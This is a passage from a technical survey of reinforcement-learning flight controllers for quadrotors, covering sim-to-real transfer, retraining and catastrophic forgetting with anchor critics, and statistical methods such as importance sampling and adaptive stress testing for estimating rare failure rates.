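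The network also controlled vehicles unlike any in its training. It flew a drone with a flexible frame and one with a mixture of two-blade and three-blade propellers, although every simulated drone had been rigid and had four identical propellers. It kept a drone hovering with 1.2 kilograms of water bottles attached. In a different simulator, it stayed in control of a quadrotor whose thrust-to-weight ratio was more than twice the highest in training, but the altitude error was large. The tests cover a wide variety of vehicles and measure how accurately the policy flies, but five laps per drone are too few to show how rarely it fails.

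### Wide ranges or accurate models

Results with unrandomized parameters seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues got their lowest error this way, and Sun and colleagues transferred policies to two drones, but the racing drones of Ferede and colleagues passed only a few gates. Differences between the experiments may explain this. The racing policies command the motors directly, so they are more exposed to errors in the motor model than the policies in the other two studies, which command thrust and rotation rates. The racing drones' parameters also came from manual flights rather than a test stand, and the drones flew at up to 13 metres per second, compared with 2.5 in Chen and colleagues' fastest figure-eight.

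An accurate model becomes inaccurate when the aircraft changes. In SimpleFlight's tests, a 30% error in mass made the drone fail, and a camera or a larger battery can easily add 30% to the mass of a small quadrotor. An engineer could remeasure the drone and retrain the policy after each change, but this does not help with a change in mid-flight, such as a damaged propeller.

Rao and colleagues rely on wide randomization instead of precise measurement. They simulated 500 versions of a quadrotor, with mass and thrust varying by up to 50%, and collected 20,000 flights of 10 seconds each. They trained a network on these flights to predict the drone's motion. A conventional planner then used the predictions to choose commands, so they transferred a learned model to the real drone rather than a policy.

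They flew the drone along five outdoor paths, five times each. The mean position error ranged from 24 centimetres on a circle with a top speed of 2.5 metres per second to 45 centimetres on a path with a top speed of 7.2 metres per second. With different propellers, the error was 33 to 39 centimetres on three of the paths, and with a 300-gram payload it was 46 to 53 centimetres. The drone remained usable after both changes without retraining, but its errors were too large for flight in tight spaces. Some of the error may come from satellite positioning, which Chen and Eschmann and their colleagues avoided by using motion-capture cameras indoors.

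Policies trained with randomization can still fly precisely. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used several kinds of randomization to train a policy that flies a quadrotor through a tilted rectangular gap with 5 centimetres of clearance on either side. The policy has a camera and motion sensors but no measurement of position or velocity. It succeeded in 29 of 30 real flights when the gap was rolled by up to 60 degrees, and in 27 of 30 at steeper angles. A separate policy for gaps pitched forwards or backwards succeeded in all 15 flights at 30 degrees, 12 of 15 at 45 degrees and 11 of 15 at 60 degrees. Wu and colleagues attribute most failures to the missing velocity measurement. Training with a wider range of vehicles or a better motor model would not supply that measurement.

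Both approaches need to model delays accurately. Some of RAPTOR's smaller drones bobbed up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They conclude that delays in the flight software and state estimation caused more trouble than wrong physical parameters. Their simulated vehicles varied in mass, thrust and motor lag, but varying those parameters does not prepare a policy for a delay that the simulator leaves out.

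### Average and worst obstacle incursions

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, trained a policy with a safety limit that emphasises the worst moment of a flight. The drone has to reach a target among four vertical cylinders whose positions it knows. At each step $t$, a cost $c_t$ rises from near 0 far from any cylinder to about 1 at its surface and at most 2 inside it. An average would dilute one dangerous step among hundreds of safe ones, so Tan and colleagues combine the costs of a flight of $T$ steps with a smooth version of the maximum:

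$$C = \frac{1}{\kappa} \log\left(\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{\kappa c_t}\right), \qquad \kappa = 20.$$

If one step in 300 has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0, the average cost is 0.003 but $C$ is 0.71. The formula was tested on pairs of flights, one with a collision and one without. $C$ was higher for the flight with the collision in 99.8% of pairs, while the sum of the costs was higher for that flight in 69.7%.

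The same formula combines the 256 flights of a training batch, but with $\kappa = 5$, which brings it closer to an average. If one flight touches a cylinder for a single step and the other 255 stay far away, the combined value is about 0.03, well below the limit of 0.35. The method therefore gives more weight to a brief danger within a flight than to a dangerous flight within a batch. The policy reached its target in all 10,240 simulated test flights but collided in 0.44% of them.

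Tan and colleagues then moved the policy, without retraining, to Gazebo, a second simulator with more realistic dynamics and a separate low-level controller. They flew 100 trajectories and recorded the drone's deepest incursion into a cylinder on each. The mean rose from 0.1 millimetres in the original simulator to 18.8 in Gazebo, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The penalty for velocity-tracking errors rose by only 13%, so an engineer who looked only at tracking would have concluded that the policy had transferred almost perfectly.

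Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the cylinders during training to make up for the incursions. The extra margin would have to cover the deepest incursion, 97 millimetres, because a margin based on the mean of 19 millimetres would be too small for the deeper ones. It would also have to include the size of the drone, because Tan and colleagues measure distance from the drone's centre of mass, and the propellers would hit a cylinder before the centre reached its surface.

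On a real quadrotor, the policy flew a tenth of the Gazebo test cases without any incursion. It then flew a harder circuit of 12 legs around four closely spaced cylinders. The cylinders existed only in the policy's inputs, and other objects stood in for them. The drone flew 11 legs without a collision, but on the other leg it went up to 8 centimetres inside a cylinder. That was more than four times the mean depth in Gazebo and close to the deepest incursion there.

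## Retraining on flight data and forgetting rare situations

Zero-shot transfer doesn't change the policy's weights after simulator training, so errors caused by the individual drone recur on every flight. Engineers can correct such errors by training the policy further on data from the real aircraft. Researchers call this fine-tuning, or live adaptation if it happens during flight. El Mabsout and colleagues used it mainly to fix erratic motor commands.

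Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses behaviour it learned earlier as it trains on new data. In a flight controller, the responses to rare situations are most at risk, because flight data seldom contain those situations.

### How gentle flights erase hard manoeuvres

Real flights have to begin gently, so El Mabsout and colleagues expect retraining to move on to harder manoeuvres only as the policy adapts. Until then, nearly all the flight data records small errors and low motor commands.

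Suppose a policy has a single weight $k$, and its command is $k$ times the rotation error. Training in simulation gave $k = 1$, but the real drone hovers more smoothly with $k = 0.5$. Retraining on gentle flight then halves $k$, which also halves the response to a violent roll, even though the data contain no violent rolls. A network with more than 1,600 weights could weaken its small responses and keep its large ones, but training on gentle flight wouldn't penalise it for weakening both.

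Simulated records in the replay buffer protect the old behaviour only until new records replace them. El Mabsout and colleagues' drone sends 244 observations a second to a computer on the ground. If each observation replaces the oldest record, a buffer of a million records will contain no simulated data after 68 minutes of flight.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of forgetting outside flight control in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They divide a task's states into CLOSE states, which the policy visits from the start of fine-tuning, and FAR states, which it reaches only later. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. The policy could already do the last two jobs. It forgot them while learning the first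 two, and relearned them so slowly that fine-tuning was no better than training from scratch.

A policy can fail even if it has forgotten only part of what it learned. Wołczyk and colleagues examined the task of pushing an object around a wall. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the success rate had dropped to zero, although the network still gave a high probability to the right action in some states.

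For a drone, gentle flight corresponds to the CLOSE states and violent manoeuvres to the FAR states. The robot arm can't finish its task without reaching the FAR states, so training eventually returns to them. A drone, however, may never meet a strong gust during retraining, and then nobody will notice that it has lost the ability to handle one until it meets one in flight.

### Two critics and two buffers

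El Mabsout and colleagues' remedy is to keep the critic from simulation, which they call the anchor critic, and to train a second critic on real flight. The October 2024 version of their paper describes the following procedure:

1. The program trains a policy and a critic in the simulator and saves the replay buffer.
2. The drone flies with this policy, and the program stores the real transitions in a separate buffer.
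3. The program trains the new critic on real transitions only. It also continues to train the anchor critic, on simulated transitions only. Both critics' targets use the action that the current policy would take next, so the anchor critic estimates how well the retrained policy would do in the simulator.
4. The program draws states from both buffers and adjusts the policy to raise the product of the two critics' estimates.

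Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so dividing each estimate by $1/(1-\gamma)$ puts it on the same scale. Let $\bar Q_{\text{real}}$ and $\bar Q_{\text{sim}}$ be the scaled estimates of the new critic and the anchor critic, and $D_{\text{real}}$ and $D_{\text{sim}}$ the two buffers. The policy update minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s_r \sim D_{\text{real}},\, s_s \sim D_{\text{sim}}}\left[\,\bar Q_{\text{real}}(s_r, \pi_\theta(s_r)) \cdot \bar Q_{\text{sim}}(s_s, \pi_\theta(s_s))^{\,w}\,\right].$$

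The anchor weight $w$ sets how strongly the policy has to preserve its performance in simulation. At $w = 0$, the method is plain fine-tuning. This example compares the current policy with two possible updates.

| Policy | Value in real flight | Value in simulation | Product, $w = 1$ | Product, $w = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 | 0.783 |
| Cautious update | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.739 | 0.811 |
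| Drastic update | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.616 | 0.819 |

At $w = 1$ the cautious update is best and the drastic one is worse than no update, but at $w = 0.2$ the drastic update is best. El Mabsout and colleagues chose a product because, like a logical "and", it is close to zero if either value is.

They use the same idea to keep the motor commands smooth. Their version of DDPG multiplies the critic's estimate by terms of the form $w_T/(w_T + L_T)$, where $L_T$ measures how much the commands change from one step to the next and $w_T$ is a constant. Such a term is 1 for constant commands and approaches 0 for erratic ones. In simulation they trained six controllers with these terms multiplied together and six with penalties added up, as in CAPS. The multiplied version learned faster, and its results varied much less between training runs.

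### Whether simulated and real records can share a buffer

A simpler method would put simulated and real records in one buffer and train a single critic on both. El Mabsout and colleagues argue against this because the critic could not distinguish simulated records from real ones. The environment would then be a hidden variable, which would break the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. They add that the two sets of records would be hard to balance, which could lead to the reward skew they derive for hover data.

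Mixing simulated and real records without labels is a problem because the source of each record becomes a hidden variable. A critic trained on equal numbers of each learns the value of a nonexistent drone that switches at random between simulated and real physics at every step.

But a programmer could remove the ambiguity by giving the critic an extra input that is 0 for simulated records and 1 for real ones. Only the policy runs in flight, and it would not need this input. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly gave their critic the exact mass and drag of each simulated drone. Policies trained with domain randomization also learn from records of many vehicles whose differences they cannot observe, and these policies transfer to hardware. The argument is therefore much stronger against a critic that cannot distinguish simulated from real records than against a policy that learns from both.

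The program can also control the balance directly by drawing half of every batch from simulated records and half from flight records, regardless of how many there are of each. Wołczyk and colleagues cite earlier work that did this successfully with old and new data. Neither a fixed share nor separate critics make the flight records more varied, and the designers still have to choose either the share of simulated records or the anchor weight.

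In Wołczyk and colleagues' robot-arm test, keeping the old records in the replay buffer was the second-best method tried and did far better than plain fine-tuning. This weakens the general case against mixing old and new records, but the test was easier than a move to hardware because both sets of records came from the same simulated arm. El Mabsout and colleagues compared separate critics with plain fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether separate critics do better than a labelled or evenly drawn mixture.

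### Pendulum, Reacher and LunarLander

El Mabsout and colleagues first tried anchors on a simulated pendulum that a motor holds at a chosen angle. They trained a policy to hold it leaning left, then retrained the policy to hold it leaning right. After plain fine-tuning, the policy held the pendulum only to the right, but with an anchor it held the pendulum upright. The results were the same with DDPG, SAC and TD3.

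With an upright pendulum, the anchor pulls the policy back towards its old behaviour, but the resulting policy satisfies neither goal. No policy could satisfy both, because the pendulum's state doesn't indicate which goal applies. A drone's inputs differ between gentle and violent flight, so a drone policy has a better chance of handling both.

Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, is a closer match for the drone. Targets lay within 0.2 metres in the original task and within 0.1 metres in retraining, a quarter of the area. The arm's physics stayed the same. The fine-tuned policy became unstable on the original task, while the anchored policy stayed stable. A narrower range of situations is therefore enough to cause forgetting, even without a dynamics gap. The hidden-variable argument does not apply here, because both sets of records follow the same physics.

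In two other tests, El Mabsout and colleagues reduced gravity from 13 to 4 metres per second squared for the pendulum and from 10 to 2 for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land gently. They report that plain fine-tuning reduced performance on the original task in every benchmark, often within a few updates. Anchored policies did about as well as before on the original task and improved on the new one.

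### Tethered and free flights

The policies that lost control of the tethered drone when it received large commands had no anchor. They sometimes recovered and then lost control again. With an anchor, the tracking error stayed within a controllable range.

The motor commands became smoother during retraining both with and without the anchor, so an engineer who watched only the smoothness score would have thought both policies were improving. El Mabsout and colleagues blame the failures on overfitting to uniform flight data, and the Reacher results make this explanation plausible. They show the errors over time but do not report how often each policy lost control.

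For free flight they wrote SwaNNFlight, a version of the drone's firmware that can replace the network in mid-air. The drone runs the network itself and sends its observations by radio to the ground computer, which retrains the policy. Sending a new network back takes about 11 seconds, while the old one keeps flying the drone. The firmware checks the new network for transmission errors before switching to it. These are the means and standard deviations of the results before and after 15 adaptation steps with an anchor.

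| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 13.7 ± 8.47 A | 7.24 ± 3.97 A |
| Tracking error | 12.55 ± 12.22 | 14.13 ± 5.21 |
| Roughness of motor commands | 12.6 ± 0.98 | 5.85 ± 0.96 |

After retraining, the current was 47% lower. The mean tracking error rose by 13%, but its standard deviation fell by more than half. For rare failures, the narrower spread may matter more than the higher mean, because crashes come from large errors. The error two standard deviations above the mean was about 37 before retraining and 25 afterwards.

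The power savings probably did not come from the anchor, since motor commands also became smoother in the tethered flights without one, and the smoothness terms in the policy update reward this directly. The anchor seems to have preserved control during retraining. There was no free flight without an anchor for comparison, which is understandable given what had happened on the tether.

The starting policy also left plenty of room for improvement. RE+AL, an earlier controller from the same research group, drew 5.9 amperes without retraining, although the flights and perhaps the hardware were different. Live adaptation therefore reduced an inefficient policy's current draw to roughly what better simulator training had already achieved.

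El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that retraining did not noticeably improve tracking, one of its main objectives, and they don't know whether DDPG or the tuning of the smoothness terms is responsible. They also acknowledge that if the simulator differs greatly from reality, the anchor may limit adaptation so much that the policy suits neither, as the upright pendulum illustrates.

They also warn that the anchor critic becomes unreliable once the policy has changed a lot. Its buffer contains only actions that earlier policies took, so its value estimates for a very different policy are guesses about actions that were never tried in those states. They suggest keeping the simulator running during retraining. The program could then fly each new policy in simulation and add the results to the anchor's buffer, which would take computing time but would not put the drone at risk.

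### An average over situations that the designer chose

The anchor critic estimates an expected return, just like the critic it supplements. Because the program draws the simulated and real states independently, the loss also separates into a product of two averages:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s_r \sim D_{\text{real}}}\left[\bar Q_{\text{real}}\right] \cdot \mathbb{E}_{s_s \sim D_{\text{sim}}}\left[\bar Q_{\text{sim}}^{\,w}\right].$$

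The logical "and" applies to simulation as a whole and reality as a whole, so within the simulated buffer, good performance in common situations can still make up for bad performance in rare ones.

Suppose violent manoeuvres make up 1% of the simulated buffer, and retraining reduces the policy's value in them from 0.9 to 0.3. At $w = 1$, the average over the buffer falls from 0.900 to 0.894, and a 0.7% rise in the real-flight value compensates. If violent manoeuvres make up 30% of the buffer, the average falls to 0.72, and the real-flight value would have to rise by 25%, for instance from 0.8 to its maximum of 1.

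So the method corrects the distribution of the data but still uses an expectation. It works to the extent that designers have made critical situations common in the simulator. In the May 2025 revision of *Sim-Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation*, El Mabsout, Roozkhosh and colleagues (2023) make this choice central. They argue that designers express their priorities through the tasks and starting states they choose for the simulator as well as through the reward, and they describe the simulation critics as "anchors for design intent".

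Controllers A and B show how much this choice matters. B's scaled value is 0.92 in calm air but 0.66 just after the gust it handles wrongly, while A's is 0.90 throughout. B therefore scores higher than A on an anchor unless more than one in 13 of the anchor's states come just after such a gust. In real flight B meets the gust once in 9 million steps, so designers would have to make it far more common in the simulator for A to score higher.

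A designer could use a separate anchor for each critical situation to make the method depend less on these shares. With one anchor for ordinary flight and another for violent manoeuvres, the fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would reduce the whole product by two thirds, regardless of the manoeuvres' share of the records. Each anchor would still average over the situations assigned to it.

### Preserving actions or preserving performance

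Most of the methods that Wołczyk and colleagues tested hold on to the old policy itself instead of its value. The simplest, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing the network's weights:

$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is a weight before fine-tuning, and $F_i$ is large for weights that strongly affected the old policy's outputs. Behavioural cloning stores a set of old states and penalises the new policy for acting differently from the old one in those states. Kickstarting applies the same penalty in the states the new policy visits.

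The choice of states made a large difference. On the robot arm, behavioural cloning was best and completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts. Kickstarting failed because it made the policy copy the old one even on jobs the old one could not do. In the computer game NetHack, where the old policy played reasonably well from the start, kickstarting was best and raised the record for a neural network from 5,000 to more than 10,000 points. Even there, it had trouble preserving a skill needed only on deeper levels, because early play contained no examples of it. Behavioural cloning kept training the policy on stored examples of that skill.

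For a drone, this suggests that a penalty computed on data from gentle flight would do little to preserve the controller's ability to fly violent manoeuvres. The stored states have to include states from those manoeuvres, and an anchor's buffer can hold them.

Behavioural cloning would also preserve the old policy's faults. If a policy learned in simulation to switch its motors rapidly, cloning would penalise smoother commands in every stored state. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retaining a poor policy can block improvement. An anchor critic allows the commands to change as long as the simulated value stays high, but it relies on the critic's estimates, whereas cloning needs only the old network's outputs. El Mabsout and colleagues did not test cloning on their drone, so it is unclear which method would protect rare manoeuvres better.

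In *Skill Transfer and Discovery for Sim-to-Real Learning*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2024) kept part of the critic instead. Their critic computes a Q-value as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers a network derives from the state and action. They froze the features learned in simulation and added new ones learned from real flights. Training favours new features that do not duplicate the old ones and penalises the policy for departing from the simulator policy.

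They tested this on a Crazyflie that carried 6 to 8 grams of extra equipment, about a quarter of its weight. On a figure-eight, retraining cut the average error from 14.1 to 9.8 centimetres, the same error as the drone's built-in controller. A second Crazyflie, which had a faulty motor, could not hold its height before retraining, but hovered steadily after training on 20 take-offs and landings. They tested each drone on the task they had retrained it on. The penalty for departing from the simulator policy applies only in states from the real flights, so it resembles kickstarting and does not directly protect manoeuvres that the drone never flew. The policy was a conventional controller with adjustable constants, which limits how far retraining can change its behaviour in other situations.

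### Adapting to present conditions within seconds

Some researchers accept a degree of forgetting in exchange for speed. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as continuous "overfitting" to the current conditions. The method starts from a policy trained on a very simple quadrotor model. During flight, the program repeatedly fits a residual model to the last 2 seconds of data when the drone hovers, or the last 5 seconds when it follows a path. Every 5 seconds, it retrains the policy in the corrected simulator for about 1.5 seconds by differentiating through the equations of motion.

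In simulated hovering, Pan and colleagues applied a constant push of 2 metres per second squared along each axis. The steady error was 10.5 centimetres with their method, 23.1 with DATT (the learned controller that Chen and colleagues also tested) and 122.8 without adaptation. The same push made DATT crash on a circle and a figure-eight, but it was twice as strong as any push in DATT's training. Without a push, DATT followed the circle more accurately than their method, with an error of 5.8 centimetres against 16.7.

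On hardware, a small quadrotor with 37% extra mass adapted to a fan's wind in two or three updates, which took 10 to 15 seconds. That is fast enough for a new payload or a steady wind, but a half-second gust ends before the next update.

A 5-second buffer also rarely contains unusual events. If a situation lasts an instant and occurs once a minute, the buffer has no example of it 11 times out of 12. This does less harm than it would in a replay buffer, because the program uses the flight data only to correct the simulator, and the policy retrains on simulated flights. A designer could include violent manoeuvres in those flights, but the simulator's correction would still be based on the drone's last few seconds of flight and could be badly wrong for a fast roll.

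One variant freezes the original network and trains a small add-on to it. This variant adapted about as well as full retraining. Removing the add-on would restore the simulator policy exactly, but while the add-on is active, it can still spoil the response to a rare event.

*Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to make a drone faster. Its residual model also corrects rotation rates, and the program retrains the policy on short simulated flights that begin in states the real drone has just passed through. The paper calls these flights "anchored", meaning that the training stays close to recent real flight. El Mabsout and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for training that stays close to the original simulation.

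The program also adjusts a time scale $\alpha$, which stretches or compresses the schedule for a fixed path. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the drone has half the original time. The program lowers

$$J(\alpha) = \lambda_{\text{speed}}\,\alpha + \lambda_{\text{safe}} \sum_k \Psi\big(E_k(\alpha) - E_{\text{max}}\big),$$

where $E_k$ is the predicted tracking error at step $k$, $E_{\text{max}}$ is the permitted error, and the two $\lambda$ are weights. The function $\Psi$ is close to zero while the error is well below the limit and rises steadily above it. The drone therefore speeds up while it tracks well and slows down when it does not.

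In about 100 seconds of flight, the top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second on a straight back-and-forth path, and from 2.2 to 7.2 on a figure-eight. The best figure-eight lap took 2.60 seconds, compared with a theoretical minimum of 2.24 for an ideal drone with the same command limits. The method also adapted to clipped propellers and a 60-gram payload on a 192-gram drone. Tracking was poor at first, but the error dropped sharply after one update. The time for an inspection flight past three landmarks, in wind from a fan, fell from 12 seconds to 7.

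This gradual speeding up can counter the skew towards gentle flight, because the data become more demanding as the policy improves. The skew may then reverse. After 12 updates, the recent records cover one path flown at high speed, and the policy could have become worse at hovering or at turns that are not on that path.

Neither study reports a test of forgetting. In their main results, Pan and colleagues tested each policy on the task it had been adapted to, either hovering or following a particular path. Ren and colleagues flew the same path at increasing speeds, so the later flights were harder but had the same shape. They note that the path shapes are fixed and that their residual model is poor near the edges of the flight conditions because it learns only from stable flight. Measuring forgetting would require adapting a policy on one path, then comparing its performance before and after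 adaptation on a manoeuvre that was not part of that path. El Mabsout and colleagues came closest to such a test when they occasionally gave a tethered drone large commands.

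## Estimating how often a controller will fail

El Mabsout and colleagues occasionally gave a tethered drone a large command and found that its retrained policy could lose control, but they did not learn how often it would. Measuring how often a failure happens takes far more flights than the few that can show it is possible, or a better way of choosing which flights to run.

The quantity to measure is the failure probability, the chance that a flight contains a failure that the designers have defined, such as tumbling or hitting the ground. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all trajectories with such a failure, then

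$$p_F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\tau \in \mathcal{F}\}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a flight with a failure and 0 for any other. The expected return averages over the same trajectory distribution, but the failure probability ignores how smoothly the drone flew and how late it crashed. Controller B has a higher expected return than controller A, yet it fails in 1 of 60 ten-minute flights and A never does.

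A failure probability is meaningful only with a stated unit, such as per hour or per flight, and stated conditions. At a constant rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour, a flight of $T$ hours fails with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$. B's rate of 0.1 per hour therefore gives 1.7% for a ten-minute flight and 9.5% for an hour-long one, and both figures would change in windier weather.

### The cost of counting failures

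Suppose a controller completes $n$ independent flights without a failure. If its failure probability is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 flights without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that a drone fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 flights, engineers would need 30,000 flights without a failure, or 5,000 hours at 10 minutes per flight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule that also applies when some flights fail. The upper bound is the largest failure probability $p$ that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing no more failures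 than were observed. One failure in $n$ flights raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

A controller that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. If its true failure probability is half the permitted value, it has only a 22% chance of completing the required flights without a failure. Even if its failure probability is a tenth of the permitted value, it fails the test about one time in four.

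Estimating the probability takes more flights than bounding it. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of samples needed for a relative standard error of $\epsilon$:

$$N > \frac{1-p}{p\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% requires about a million flights, of which about 100 fail. At ten minutes each, these flights would take 19 years. For a probability of one in a billion, Corso and colleagues put the number of flights at $10^{11}$.

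Simulation makes it practical to run more test flights, but sometimes still too few to estimate how often a rare failure happens. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues tested a learned controller that had to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. A random test as long as the training would have had a 6.5% chance of showing no falls. They also compared 50 versions of the controller saved during training. In the random tests, 36 versions never fell, so the tests could not rank those 36.

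### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of flights by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then correcting for it, as Frank and colleagues did for value estimates. Let $x$ be the conditions of a flight, $p(x)$ their natural probability and $q(x)$ their probability in the test. The estimate from $n$ simulated flights is

$$\hat{p}_F = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, \mathbf{1}\{\text{flight } i \text{ fails}\}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

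The drone in the earlier example meets a violent gust in 0.1% of flights and crashes in half of those. Estimating the probability of a gust crash to within 10% by plain sampling takes about 200,000 flights. If the simulator puts a gust in half of the flights instead, each gust crash counts as 0.002 of a crash, and about 300 flights are enough.

But this drone also crashes in 1 of 10,000 flights without a gust. These crashes remain rare in the test, and each has a weight of about 2. Measuring the total failure probability to within 10% therefore still takes about 56,000 flights, compared with 167,000 for plain sampling. Importance sampling saves effort only on the causes of failure that the engineers make more common in the test.

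The ideal test would contain only failures, in their natural proportions. Nobody can set it up directly, because that requires knowing every failure and their total probability. Uesato and colleagues worked out the best choice when a tester controls only the starting conditions and the rest of the flight is random. If $f(x)$ is the chance of failure from starting condition $x$, and $p(x)$ is the natural probability of $x$, the tester should draw $x$ in proportion to $\sqrt{f(x)}\,p(x)$. If two conditions are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to lead to failure, the tester draws that one 10 times as often.

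A poor choice of $q$ can be worse than plain sampling. If it makes some fatal condition a thousand times rarer than in nature, most tests miss that condition and report too low a failure probability. A test that does include it gives it a weight of 1,000. Dietrich and colleagues prevent this by drawing some flights from the natural distribution:

$$q(x) = \alpha\, q_{\text{danger}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x).$$

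No weight can then exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 10 if 90% of flights come from the dangerous conditions. This limit also lets them prove an upper bound that holds for any number of flights. With confidence $1-\beta$,

$$p_F \le \hat{p}_F + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the weighted results. In a simulated car-following task, this bound approached the true value much faster than the binomial one. On a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller, the two bounds were almost the same after a million samples, at 0.0138 and 0.0143. Failures were probably too common in that test for importance sampling to help much. A probability near 1.4% is easy to measure by counting.

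Weights also become unreliable when a tester changes the conditions at every step, because the weight of a flight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the step weights are independent with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, the variance of their product after 1,000 steps, or four seconds of flight, is about 21,000. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) avoids the product by weighting each state according to how often it occurs in the long run. The paper tests this on queues in telecommunication networks, not on flight.

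### Learning from weaker controllers

Engineers have to find dangerous conditions before they can oversample them. A network could learn to predict them from past failures, but the humanoid controller fell so rarely that collecting enough falls would have taken longer than training the controller. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network on records from throughout the controller's training, since earlier versions fell much more often. The network used the starting pose and the stage of training to predict the chance of a fall. To find a failure, their program drew many poses at random, ran the finished controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the controller fell.

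| | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one fall (median of five controllers) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Time to find one fall | 77 hours | 6 minutes, plus 70 to train the predictor |
| Episodes to estimate the probability within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The median speed-up in finding a fall was 3,100-fold, but the speed-up in estimating the probability of a fall was only 34-fold. Estimation gained less because it has to account for every kind of fall in proportion to how often it occurs, while a search only has to find one.

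The method assumes that weaker controllers fail in related ways. Suppose the chance of failure is a product $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ depends on the starting pose and $h$ on the version of the controller. The predictor can then learn from the weaker versions how $g$ varies between poses, and an error in $h$ hardly matters because it doesn't change the ranking of the poses. A flight controller could easily break this assumption. For example, early versions might crash in any fast roll, while the finished version crashes only in gentle descents with a nearly empty battery. The predictor would then direct the tests towards fast rolls.

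Uesato and colleagues partly tested how well old failures predict new ones by replaying the starting poses that had led to falls during training, most recent first. This often found falls much faster than random testing, but for one of the five controllers none of the old poses caused a fall. The predictor still worked for that controller, which suggests that it had learned a pattern rather than a list of poses. As a safeguard, they propose running random tests alongside the predictor's and using the random result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

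### Disturbances during the flight

Besides difficult starting conditions, a controller can face gusts and sensor faults at any time in flight, so later methods choose a disturbance at every step. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an opponent with its own policy. Only failures earn a reward, and rewards are not discounted, so the value of a state is the probability of failure from that state. The program learns this value one transition at a time and makes each disturbance more likely in proportion to how much it raises the value.

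On a small grid with moving lava, where the agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes, this took 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. The 552 episodes were longer, so the number of simulated steps fell by a factor of only about nine. For larger problems, Xu and colleagues estimate the value with a Gaussian process instead of a neural network, partly because neural networks perform poorly on unbalanced data and forget what they learned earlier.

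Corso and colleagues start from less rare events. They simulate a batch of trajectories and rank them by a risk score, which for a drone could be the largest tilt. They temporarily count a fixed fraction of the worst ones as failures, make the disturbances that led to them more likely, and simulate another batch. The score that counts as a failure rises each round until it reaches that of a real failure. The method needs a graded score, so it would not have worked for Uesato and colleagues, who recorded only whether the humanoid fell. Corso and colleagues also train several disturbance policies at once, because a single policy tends to concentrate on one way of failing. On a simulated pendulum, their method was more accurate than plain sampling and used fewer samples.

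### Adaptive stress testing

Sometimes engineers mainly want to see a plausible failure so that they can fix its cause. Almost any controller fails if the wind is strong enough, so a useful search has to look for failures that are reasonably likely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that looks for the most likely one:

$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to a failure at the end},$$

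where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$. They turn this into a reinforcement learning problem in which the program's actions are the disturbances. The program receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at each step. At the end it receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the system was from failing.

Suppose that a drone would be overturned by either one gust of four standard deviations or two successive gusts of 2.5 each, and that gusts follow a normal distribution. Apart from constants, the log-probability of each gust is minus half its square. The total is $-8$ for the single strong gust followed by calm and $-6.25$ for the pair, so the pair is about six times as likely. An engineer who tested only single gusts of increasing strength would miss the more likely failure.

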